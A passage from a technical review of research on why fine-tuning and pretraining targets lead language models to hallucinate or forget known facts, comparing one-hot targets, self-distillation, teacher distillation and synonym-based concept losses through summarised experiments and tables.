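Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and $u$ is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half the examples are unknown, a model scores about 40.6% after learning only the known half and 36.4% after learning both halves. The effect also appeared for kinds of fact that were absent from the training set, but it was less than half as large.

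Many of the new errors concerned facts the base model had known. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured this loss of known facts, which is different from inventing facts about people the model does not know, although they suspected that the model had learned a general habit of answering without basis.

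They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, wrong answers fell from 57% of test questions to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. (In the surname experiments, this kind of training worked less well as surnames became more predictive.)

### How unfamiliar examples shape the guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how language models answer unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both sets. As test questions became less familiar,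 the first model's answer probabilities approached an even spread, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

The averaging argument predicts this, because a model that cannot tell the unfamiliar questions apart does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those questions. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess".

On trivia questions, a model trained on the right answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar ones gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to training questions at random, the model abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so it learned when to abstain only if training paired "I don't know" with unfamiliar questions.

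The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, which has no one-hot target. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3, so a random guess among four options averages −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but it abstained when abstaining scored 0.

For longer texts, they trained a separate reward model to score the facts in each answer. Because a reward model can also score unfamiliar facts incorrectly, they trained it to give low scores when uncertain. With this reward model, 64% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% with an ordinary reward model and 47% with fine-tuning on example biographies alone.

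### Three explanations for the lost facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) examined the errors on known facts further by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. They then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed near 96%.

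They compared three possible causes:

- **Answer cloning:** the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. Any unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- **Limited capacity:** new facts push out old ones because the network has little room left. Damage should then depend on the number of new facts.
- **Interference:** learning about one thing changes the model's answers about similar things. Damage should then depend on how much the new names resemble known ones.

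To separate these, they taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million of them, training on the name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the identifiers reduced it by about 4. Replacing the countries with invented names or identifiers made little difference.

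They also made places with partly name-like names by replacing one or two tokens of each name with random ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity measures how closely the base model's internal numbers for the new names match those for real cities, with a maximum of 1.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
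| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against limited capacity, and good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence against answer cloning. The identifiers look nothing like real places, so the model could have learned to answer without basis only for similar identifiers. The test also covered only places the model had known, so it could not show whether fine-tuning made the model more likely to invent a country for a place it had not seen in training.

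### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the network as a memory that stores each answer under a list of numbers for the subject. In a simplified version of their formula, one training step on a new place $j$ changes the score of country $y$ for a known place $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,(t_y - p_y)\,\rho_{jh}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $t_y - p_y$ is the usual push (the target minus the predicted probability for the new place), and $\rho_{jh}$ is the overlap between the two places' numbers. If the model gives Greece a probability of 0.05 for Bergadena and the right answer is Greece, the push is 0.95. Milan's score for Greece also rises, in proportion to Milan's overlap with Bergadena. After enough steps, the model may answer Greece instead of Italy for Milan. A soft target would change the push but not the overlap.

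Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and use it only to predict which kinds of name cause more forgetting. In the full account, interference grows with the number of new facts times the average squared overlap. If the similarities in the table measured overlap, a million identifiers would cause about 40 times as much interference as 10,000 name-like places, but they caused less forgetting, 4 points compared with 10.

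Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a related change inside the network, where a model fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts gave less attention to the person's name in a question. They first trained the model on facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about them. When they replaced the birth-year questions with ones about people it had not been trained on, its accuracy on known people's birth years was 25%, compared with 55% without the replacement. Accuracy on death years was only 3 points lower. The reduced attention to names resembles a shortcut, because the model relied more on the wording of the question and less on the name, which determines the answer.

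In the reasoning tasks, the damage spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that used similar words but asked something different, and by 6.7% on questions that asked the same thing in different words. Ending the training with some known facts largely repaired the damage, even for kinds of facts not included in that final training.

### Keeping the model close to what it was

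Kaplan and colleagues' simplest remedy is to train only the network's attention layers. This works by preventing the model from learning the new facts at all. Their best remedy, self-distillation, lets it learn them. They fine-tune the model briefly on known facts, save a copy, and continue with the full training set using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the ordinary log loss with a one-hot target. The second penalises movement of the model's probabilities $p$ away from the saved copy's probabilities $q$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The table compares the methods on Qwen 2.5-1.5B.

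| Training method | New facts learned | Known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning without new facts | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation therefore keeps the one-hot target and limits how far the model's predictions change. The distinction is less sharp in the mathematics. With $\lambda = 1$ and a temperature of 1, the gradient on each score is

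$$(p_i - t_i) + (p_i - q_i) = 2\left(p_i - \frac{t_i + q_i}{2}\right)$$

Apart from a factor of 2, this is the same as training on a soft target halfway between the observed answer and the copy's prediction. The equivalence is only approximate for Kaplan and colleagues' runs, which used a temperature of 0.5 in the penalty. If the copy gave Greece a probability of 0.05 for Bergadena, the combined target gives it 0.525, so Greece still becomes the most likely answer. The copy has no information about where Bergadena is. The penalty helps by preserving the relative probabilities the model already gave to plausible answers. Applying it to just the copy's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

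*PRISM* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the one-hot target, arguing that imitating it can push models to answer confidently beyond what they reliably know, and changes the loss at tokens that carry facts. But in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, one-hot targets did little damage when the facts were already known or the new names were random identifiers. The target contributes to overconfident answers, but the damage depends on what the model is learning and what similar information it already stores.

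Self-distillation also reduced forgetting in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, where accuracy on known facts ended at about 95%, compared with 85–86% after standard fine-tuning. The evidence for training only the attention layers is less consistent. According to an appendix, training all of them did not prevent forgetting, and the only approach that worked was training a single part of them. However, the figures for the 1.5-billion-weight model show that both approaches prevented forgetting.

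They also tested the remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a real instruction-tuning set. Accuracy on known facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after standard fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with only the attention layers trained. The test had 229 questions, so the loss from standard fine-tuning is about six questions. Forgetting seems to be a much smaller problem in ordinary instruction tuning than in a training set where half the facts are new to the model.

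### Does it also increase invention?

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers, including biographies of 500 people. They broke the answers in a real instruction dataset into claims and asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, several questions about each claim to see whether it recalled the claim consistently. Then they fine-tuned the model on versions of the dataset in which it knew all, half or none of the factual claims. Each version had the same questions and the same 302 refusals.

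| Known claims in training | People it refused to describe | True claims | False claims, calculated | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims cut false claims by more than half, which supports the original suspicion. However, much of the reduction came from refusals, and true claims fell too. Kang and colleagues' result suggests this happened because, in the all-known version, the training data answered questions beyond the model's knowledge only with refusals. In the other versions, some of these questions had detailed answers, so the 302 refusals were a less reliable guide to when to refuse. The lack of improvement between 0% and 50% also fits this explanation better than the idea that each unknown claim steadily increases invention.

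### What carries over to pretraining

A model starts pretraining with random weights, so every fact is unknown at first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. The models quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their loss then stayed for some time at the level of the blind guess, which uses these frequencies but no information about individuals. They learned facts about particular people only after this, and at the same point they became overconfident about people they had never read about. So in training from scratch too, learning true facts about some people can lead to unfounded confidence about others.

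Results on forgetting carry over less well from fine-tuning to pretraining. In the fine-tuning experiments, the known facts used for testing did not reappear during training. Pretraining mixes old and new facts and repeats common ones in many wordings, so later examples can restore a fact that interference has damaged. Zucchet and colleagues found that this variety also helps models learn facts in a form they can use elsewhere. A fact that appears only once is not restored this way, so interference may add to errors on rare facts, but none of these studies measured this in full-scale pretraining.

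The damage also occurs when new facts are introduced during continued pretraining. Dang and colleagues continued a model's pretraining on question-and-answer text in which all the birth years were new to it. Its accuracy on known birth years was 56%, compared with 66% when it already knew the training facts. With smaller batches, and therefore many more updates, it was 2% compared with 42%. The benefit of soft targets also depends on the stage of training. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher's probabilities helped a new model learn facts but slowed fact learning in one that had already been pretrained.

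## Does it help to train on a teacher's probabilities?

If the one-hot target teaches models false associations, a soft target should weaken them. Label smoothing and distillation both supply one.

### One position, three targets

Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from the gold token and divides it equally among all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The target for token $i$ becomes

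$$t_i^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,t_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{V}$$

Distillation usually combines a teacher model's probabilities with the observed word by mixing two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,(-\log p_{\text{gold}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $q$ and $p$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $\alpha$ is the teacher's weight. As with self-distillation, this amounts to training on one soft target, $(1-\alpha)\,t_i + \alpha\,q_i$, a weighted average of the gold token and the teacher's prediction.

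The table uses the earlier example "The nurse said that", where the model gives "she", "he" and "they" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the observed next word is "he". These three words are the whole vocabulary in this example, and every loss is a cross-entropy.

| Target | "she" | "he" | "they" | Loss | Lowest possible loss | Push on "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | +0.70 |
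| Smoothed, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 1.22 | 0.29 | +0.63 |
| Teacher's | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | +0.10 |
| Half one-hot, half teacher's | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.09 | 0.75 | +0.40 |

The losses are hard to compare because no prediction can bring the loss on a soft target to zero. With the teacher's target, training can reduce the loss by only 0.02, because the model's probabilities are already close to the teacher's.

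Label smoothing doesn't depend on the context. After "Ilse Brandt was born in", it adds as much probability to "banana" as to "Hamburg". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a model that fitted its smoothed targets perfectly would produce a random token about one time in ten under plain sampling. Smoothing makes a model less confident but doesn't teach it which alternatives are sensible. This may be why it hardly changed the hallucination rate in Wang and Sennrich's translation experiments. A teacher's probabilities depend on the context, so distillation is a better test of the critics' claim.

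### Summaries that keep to the article

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three student models on Dolly, a general set of instructions and responses. Each student learned from a larger teacher in its own model family. The researchers had also fine-tuned the teachers, which had 13, 70 and 32 billion weights, on Dolly. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same students on the observed words alone. The models then summarised news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM, a collection of BBC articles.

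Two programs scored the summaries. The first checks whether the article supports the summary. The second estimates how much of the summary is factual, based on the model's attention to the article as it wrote. The table gives each student's results at the largest teacher weight tried.

| Student | Articles | Support score, observed words only | Support score, distilled | Attention score, observed words only | Attention score, distilled |
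|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CNN/Daily Mail | 86.3 | 87.7 | 94.8 | 93.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | XSUM | 73.8 | 76.2 | 91.2 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CNN/Daily Mail | 93.5 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | XSUM | 79.2 | 80.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CNN/Daily Mail | 92.3 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | XSUM | 76.0 | 77.6 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

The support score rose in all six comparisons, but the attention score fell in three. On CNN/Daily Mail, the gains in support were at most about as large as the variation between runs with different training settings. The gains on XSUM were somewhat clearer. With a lower teacher weight, the support scores of Llama 3.1 and Qwen barely changed. On four multiple-choice tests of general ability, the distilled models mostly did about as well as the others, though Llama 3.1 lost about a point on two at the highest teacher weight.

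Nguyen and colleagues conclude that soft targets reduce hallucination. But their experiment does not isolate the effect of soft targets, because the larger teacher may also have more knowledge or be better at summarising. Training a student on one-hot targets chosen by the same teacher would have been a useful control. For Llama 2, the training data also included responses written by the teacher, so the observed words differed too.

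One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples uses an article about the rugby player Josh Strauss joining Sale Sharks. The model trained on observed words alone gave the club's history, including its founding year and trophies, none of which was in the article. The distilled model kept much closer to the text, but it also wrote that Strauss had signed a "two-year contract". Nguyen and colleagues describe this detail as a refinement, though the article they reproduce does not give the contract's length.

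The study measures faithfulness to a text in the prompt. A model can summarise an article without recalling any facts from memory, so the results are little help in judging whether it would invent facts such as a person's birthplace. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a student may inherit its teacher's hallucinations. They also suggest that distillation should ideally begin in pretraining, which they did not have the resources to test.

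### Soft targets from the start of training

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested distillation in pretraining. They trained 24 teachers of four sizes, each on 10 to 300 billion tokens of educational web text. With each teacher, they trained new students with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens each, using six values of $\alpha$. They compared these students with one trained on observed words alone.

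The table shows the improvement over that ordinary student for some of the teachers. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average log loss, so a 1% improvement means the loss fell by about 0.01. The third measure is the average relative improvement in accuracy across 15 multiple-choice tests.

| Teacher's weights | Teacher's training tokens | Perplexity, same kind of text | Perplexity, other kinds of text | Accuracy |
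|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 10 billion | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7 billion | 50 billion | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion | 50 billion | +3.9% | +7.3% | +3.2% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

These gains are modest. The ordinary student averaged about 40% on the tests, so a relative improvement of 4.3% is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu also picked the best of six values of $\alpha$ separately for each measure, which inflates the gains.

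The teacher in the third row is the most relevant to the dispute. It was the same size as the student, had the same amount of training, and was also trained on one-hot targets, yet learning from its probabilities improved the student on all three measures. The variance argument predicts this gain, because the teacher's probabilities are less noisy than single observed words. But the teacher was trained on partly different passages from the same collection, so some of the benefit may come from extra text.

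If soft targets help mainly by reducing noise, they should help less when there is more data. Lu and Liu repeated this comparison, training both teacher and student on 300 billion tokens. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the gain on the same kind of text fell from 1.0% to 0.2%, the gain on other text from 3.0% to 2.8%, and the gain in accuracy from 1.5% to 1.0%. These declines are consistent with this explanation, although each figure comes from one pair of models.

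Removing the one-hot target altogether generally made the student worse. With the same equally matched teacher and $\alpha = 1$, the student's perplexity was about 6% higher than with ordinary training on both kinds of text. The student needed the observed words unless its teacher was much stronger. These results are consistent with the observed word being a noisy source of accurate information and the teacher being a less noisy source with its own errors. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that the observed word is a harmful target.

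Lu and Liu found that distillation lowered perplexity by 4–12% on tokens where the ordinary model's probabilities were most spread out, but by at most about 1% on easy tokens, where the probabilities were concentrated on a few words. They calculated from a formula that label smoothing should instead help most on easy tokens, so they conclude that distillation transfers knowledge. However, they did not train a smoothed model for comparison. Most of the successful students also predicted better than the ordinary model while spreading their probability more widely, which gives some support to the critics' complaint about overconfidence.

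When the observed token was among the teacher's top ten predictions but not the ordinary model's, the student's perplexity improved by 30–40%. In the reverse case, it got 55–65% worse. Part of both changes would appear without any teaching, because Lu and Liu sorted the tokens by how well the ordinary model predicted them, and another model's results on tokens selected that way will tend to be less extreme. Still, the result gives a plausible reason to keep the observed token in the loss, since doing so limits the damage where the teacher is wrong.

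The study's closest thing to a hallucination test is a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The ordinary student scored 21.4%. Of the 24 distilled students, 13 scored higher, 9 scored lower and 2 scored the same, and their scores ranged from 19.0% to 23.6%. Training on the teacher's probabilities had no consistent effect on how often the student chose the misconception.

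### Why facts gain less than reasoning

He and colleagues compared pretraining with mid-training, a later stage that continues next-word training on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. Their student models had about a billion weights. The pretraining group started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The mid-training group had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued for 60 billion more. Both groups used the same mixture of texts, so differences in the data cannot explain why their results differed.

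A moderate amount of distillation improved reasoning at both stages. It also improved factual recall in pretraining, but in mid-training no teacher or value of $\alpha$ matched ordinary training on recall. The table gives average scores in mid-training with a teacher with 7 billion weights. Forward distillation uses the loss above. Reverse distillation swaps $p$ and $q$ in the KL term, which penalises the student more for giving high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

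| Training | Reasoning | Factual recall | Multiple-choice knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 10.5 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
| Observed words only | 26.1 | 30.3 | 41.3 |
| Forward distillation, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 36.1 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| Reverse distillation, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 38.8 | 28.5 | 47.7 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 49.3 |

The distilled models still learned facts, but they gained 1.4 to 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 for ordinary training. On the multiple-choice tests the distilled models did better, perhaps because the student picked up the question format from its instruction-tuned teacher. Before mid-training, the student scored close to chance on most of those tests.

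The teacher averaged 41.5 on the same recall tests, so the problem was not simply that it lacked the facts. He and colleagues trace the problem to cases where the teacher's probabilities are spread over many possible words. They sorted facts into five groups by the entropy of the teacher's prediction at the first word of the answer. By the end of ordinary pretraining, a student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and 5% of those in the highest. So the facts the student still hadn't learned at the start of mid-training were mostly ones on which the teacher gave weak guidance.

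A spread-out target weakens the push towards the right answer. If the student gives that answer a probability of $p$ and the teacher gives it $q$, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no temperature scaling the push is

$$0.5\,(1-p) + 0.5\,(q-p)$$

Suppose a biography gives Ilse Brandt's birthplace as Chicago, but the teacher assigns Chicago a probability of only 0.1. If the student assigns it 0.3, ordinary training pushes its score up by 0.7 and distillation by 0.25. If the student has already reached 0.6, distillation pushes the score down by 0.05, even though the text is correct, because the student would settle at 0.55. In He and colleagues' measurements, distillation roughly halved the push for the facts with the highest teacher entropy.

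The teacher's alternatives are informative where several wordings or steps would work, but mostly false where only one answer is true. Spreading credit over more words is therefore not always better.

Switch Distillation, the method He and colleagues propose, follows from this. It trains on the teacher's probabilities at the 20% of positions where their entropy is lowest, and on the observed word everywhere else. It had the best reasoning score in the comparison, and on factual recall it came closest to ordinary training. After the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it scored slightly higher than ordinary training on recall too, 28.2 to 27.5.

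One variation kept the same positions but replaced the teacher's probabilities with a one-hot target for its top token. Factual recall rose by 1.3 points and reasoning fell by 6.4, so the soft target had helped reasoning and slightly hurt recall. This is the cleanest test of soft targets in these studies, because the teacher and the positions stayed the same. However, the recall scores count only right answers, so they do not show whether a model that missed a fact invented another or expressed doubt.

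### People as teachers

An older idea was to replace the teacher model with people. *Cloze Distillation* (Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy, 2020) used 55 short texts in which 470 people had guessed the next word at 2,689 points. Each point had about 40 guesses, with 15 different words among them. People often knew what kind of word was coming without knowing which one. For example, after "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still", the original text has "blocked", which only 7% of people guessed. The most common guesses were "closed" and "covered", and 72% of all guesses ended in "-ed".

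Eisape and colleagues mixed the observed word with these human guesses, as in ordinary distillation, and fine-tuned a small language model of an older type on the result. The model became better at predicting how long readers look at each word, and its probabilities came closer to human guesses it had not trained on. Both tests measure similarity to human readers rather than factual accuracy.

Collecting human guesses is far too expensive for pretraining. According to *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024), even the largest collections have only 40 to 100 guesses per context. Collecting 40 for every position in Lu and Liu's student run would require 2 trillion guesses. Human guesses may also help larger models less. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*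 (2026) reports that larger Pythia models, which learn only from observed words, match human guesses better than smaller ones.

Using people as the teacher would not stop a model from guessing from names either. Forty people asked to complete "Ilse Brandt was born in" would probably name German-speaking cities, because they would rely on the name just as the model does.

### What the student inherits

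A teacher that learned from the same text has learned the same associations. Suppose that 90.2% of the people called Brandt come from Vienna, as in the surname example, and that the teacher knows this pattern but has not memorised individual biographies. It gives Vienna 0.902 after every Brandt. The observed birthplaces average out to the same figure, so the student's average target is

$$(1-\alpha) \times 0.902 + \alpha \times 0.902 = 0.902$$

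No value of $\alpha$ weakens the association. Distillation may even teach it faster, because a single sentence about one Brandt provides the full 0.902, while a student trained only on observed words needs sentences about many Brandts to estimate it. Reducing noise helps the student avoid learning chance links, such as one between nurses' pronouns and Tuesdays, but it also makes links that really are in the text easier to learn.

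A teacher can correct the association only if its probabilities differ from the averages in the student's text. They might differ because the teacher was trained on a better-balanced collection of text, or because it memorized that this Ilse Brandt came from Chicago.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested how shortcuts pass from teacher to student in text and image classifiers, which choose from a few labels and do not write text. A typical text task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a typical shortcut is to answer yes whenever the two share many words. The researchers trained models with ordinary methods and with eight methods meant to discourage shortcuts, then measured the gap between accuracy on ordinary test examples and on examples where the shortcut fails.

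Students usually relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, and a larger teacher did not reliably help. In one case where no method was used to reduce shortcuts, replacing a small student's teacher with a larger one widened the gap between accuracy on ordinary and difficult examples from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students also had a wider gap than models of the same size trained without a teacher. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the teacher's remaining bias adds further spurious correlations. But distillation raised accuracy on the ordinary examples and left accuracy on the difficult ones almost unchanged. These results are therefore evidence that a teacher failed to remove the shortcut, but only weak evidence that it made the student's answers worse.

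They also found that distilled classifiers tended to be more confident than those trained without a teacher, whereas Nguyen and colleagues expect soft targets to reduce confidence.

A student may learn a shortcut even when its teacher doesn't use it. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023) used teachers that were image classifiers trained to avoid shortcuts, and found that ordinary distillation often produced a biased student when the student's training images contained a spurious correlation. On the groups of images where they performed worst, these students did worse than models trained to avoid shortcuts without a teacher. This is probably because the student sees only the teacher's answers. If nearly every duck in the training images is on water, a student that recognises water will agree on nearly every image with a teacher that recognises ducks by their shape.

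Training a student to match how its teacher reaches predictions, as well as the predictions themselves, can help. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) added artificial correlations to images. Students trained with simple distillation methods fell to nearly random accuracy on test data, but a method that matched the teacher in both ways kept accuracy high. This requires a teacher that doesn't rely on the added correlations.

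Researchers could use the surname experiment to test whether a student model that generates text inherits its teacher's guessing. They would train a teacher on invented biographies in which surname and city are strongly correlated, then train one student on the teacher's probabilities and another on the observed words. If the averaging argument is right, both students should name the correlated city about equally often for people they have never read about. If the one-hot target causes the guessing, the student trained on probabilities should name that city less often than the other student.

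## Does it help to credit other words or to use rewards?

Training can credit only the observed word and words that mean the same, which is more selective than using a teacher's probabilities. In "She rang her mother", "mother" and "mom" form a concept set, a group of words that could replace the observed word without changing the meaning. Other researchers keep the observed word as the standard but score predictions with rewards, as in reinforcement learning.

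### Two losses for the same synonyms

Iyer and colleagues average the log losses of all the words in the concept set $T$:

$$L_{\text{average}} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \log p_t$$

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, add up the probabilities first and then take the logarithm:

$$L_{\text{sum}} = -\log \sum_{t \in T} p_t$$

The table compares the two for a set with two words, where the text has "mom".

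| "mom" | "mother" | Other words | One-hot loss | Averaged loss | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 2.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

Averaging the loss over both words amounts to training on a soft target that gives each word an equal share, so the loss is lowest when each has a probability of 0.5. The probabilities of a model that fitted such targets perfectly would no longer match the word frequencies in the text. It would write "mom" as often as "mother" even in court reports, where "mother" is far more common.

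The summed loss depends only on the words' total probability, so every split of that total gives the same loss. Training on it can still change the split. If "mom" has a probability of 0.6 and "mother" 0.2, the averaged loss lowers the score of "mom" by 0.10 and raises that of "mother" by 0.30. The summed loss raises them by 0.15 and 0.05, so the word that is already ahead gains more.

### Replacing nouns in the training text

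Iyer and colleagues continued training Llama-3-8B on YouTube comments, abstracts of scientific papers, *New York Times* abstracts, and a mixture of the three, with about 8,000 sentences in each set. They took alternatives for the nouns either from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, or from a language model given the whole sentence. Some alternatives were synonyms, and others were hypernyms, which are broader terms such as "dessert" for "cake".

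They tried the averaged loss and a simpler method, data augmentation, which adds copies of each sentence with the noun replaced and keeps the ordinary log loss. The baseline models trained on repeated copies of the original sentences. For models trained on the mixture, the table gives perplexity on new text from the same mixture. Lower is better.

| Training | Synonym models | Hypernym models |
|---|---|---|
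| Original sentences, repeated | 123 | 63 |
| Augmentation, alternatives from a language model | 141 | 56 |
| Augmentation, alternatives from the dictionary | 131 | 64 |
| Averaged loss, alternatives from a language model | 2,717 | 244 |
| Averaged loss, alternatives from the dictionary | 2,717 | 228 |

The paper's headline claim of lower perplexity holds for its best augmented model, but the averaged loss made perplexity nearly four times as high with hypernyms and 22 times as high with synonyms. Some increase is unavoidable, because the averaged loss takes probability away from the observed word. But splitting the probability equally among five nouns would make perplexity only five times as high, and only at the nouns. The much larger increase with synonyms suggests that the training damaged the model more widely.

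Iyer and colleagues also report that concept training makes models less sensitive to a change in the kind of text. They divide a model's perplexity on an unfamiliar kind of text by the perplexity of a similar model trained on that kind, so a ratio of 1 means that the change did not raise perplexity. But most of the published ratios use a perplexity based on the concept loss. For models trained on news and tested on YouTube comments, the ratio is 1.02 for the averaged loss with dictionary hypernyms and 1.21 for the baseline. Recalculating both from ordinary perplexity gives 1.49 and 1.08, so the baseline does better on that measure.

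After fine-tuning on seven classification tests, concept models had most of the best scores. But on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a baseline reached 87.2% and the best concept model 85.5%. There were 32 concept models and only nine baselines, so concept training had more chances to produce a high score.

*Every Part Has Its Role* (Iyer and Shani, 2026), a follow-up, reports less favourable results for augmentation. Augmentation lowered perplexity by an average of 5.5% for models trained on news but raised it by 8.2% for those trained on scientific abstracts. Replacing nouns reduced average accuracy on the seven tests in six of eight settings, while replacing verbs improved it in six. The largest average gain from replacing verbs was 4.5 points, nearly all of which could come from a 30.9-point rise on one test, GLUE.

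### Testing synonyms against random words

Zhang and colleagues tested the summed loss on nine Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 1 to 8 billion weights, training each on about two million tokens of web text. At every single-token noun, verb or adjective, they searched the model's 100 most likely predictions for synonyms. They kept either the words whose internal representations resembled the observed word's or the words that an instruction-tuned version of the model classified as interchangeable with it. They used the ordinary log loss at all other positions.

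Spreading probability over several words might help a model whatever the words mean, so Zhang and colleagues also trained models with random sets of words of the same size. Models trained with real synonyms agreed more closely with human judgements of how similar two sentences are than those trained with random sets, and did better on three sets of science questions. They also did better than models trained on sentences with replaced words, the method that had worked best for Iyer and colleagues. On three tests of commonsense reasoning, the summed loss did no better than ordinary training.

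Compared with ordinary training, the summed loss lowered perplexity on nouns, verbs and adjectives but raised it by one to two points over all tokens. Zhang and colleagues lowered perplexity on those three word classes even further by keeping the one-hot target and multiplying its loss by five at the same positions. This model agreed less well with human judgements of similarity. So the synonyms seem to have improved how the model represents meaning, but a one-hot target with more weight was enough to improve its predictions of these words.

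### How Conceptizer scores "sun safety"

Zheng and Shani use one fixed list of 9,061 concepts for all models. Their method, Conceptizer, adds a concept loss to the ordinary log loss at selected words. It works as follows for "practice the following sun", where the text continues with "safety":

1. Language models and WordNet propose 43 replacements for "safety". A judge model keeps "protection", "prevention" and "care".
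2. "Safety" gets a weight of 1. The others get 0.96, 0.63 and 0.11, depending on how often the judge accepted them in 25 sentences containing "safety". As shares of the total, the four weights are 37%, 36%, 23% and 4%.
3. Conceptizer turns these shares into a target over concepts. Concept 1450, which includes "safety", "protection" and "security", gets 68.7%, and 68 other concepts share the rest.
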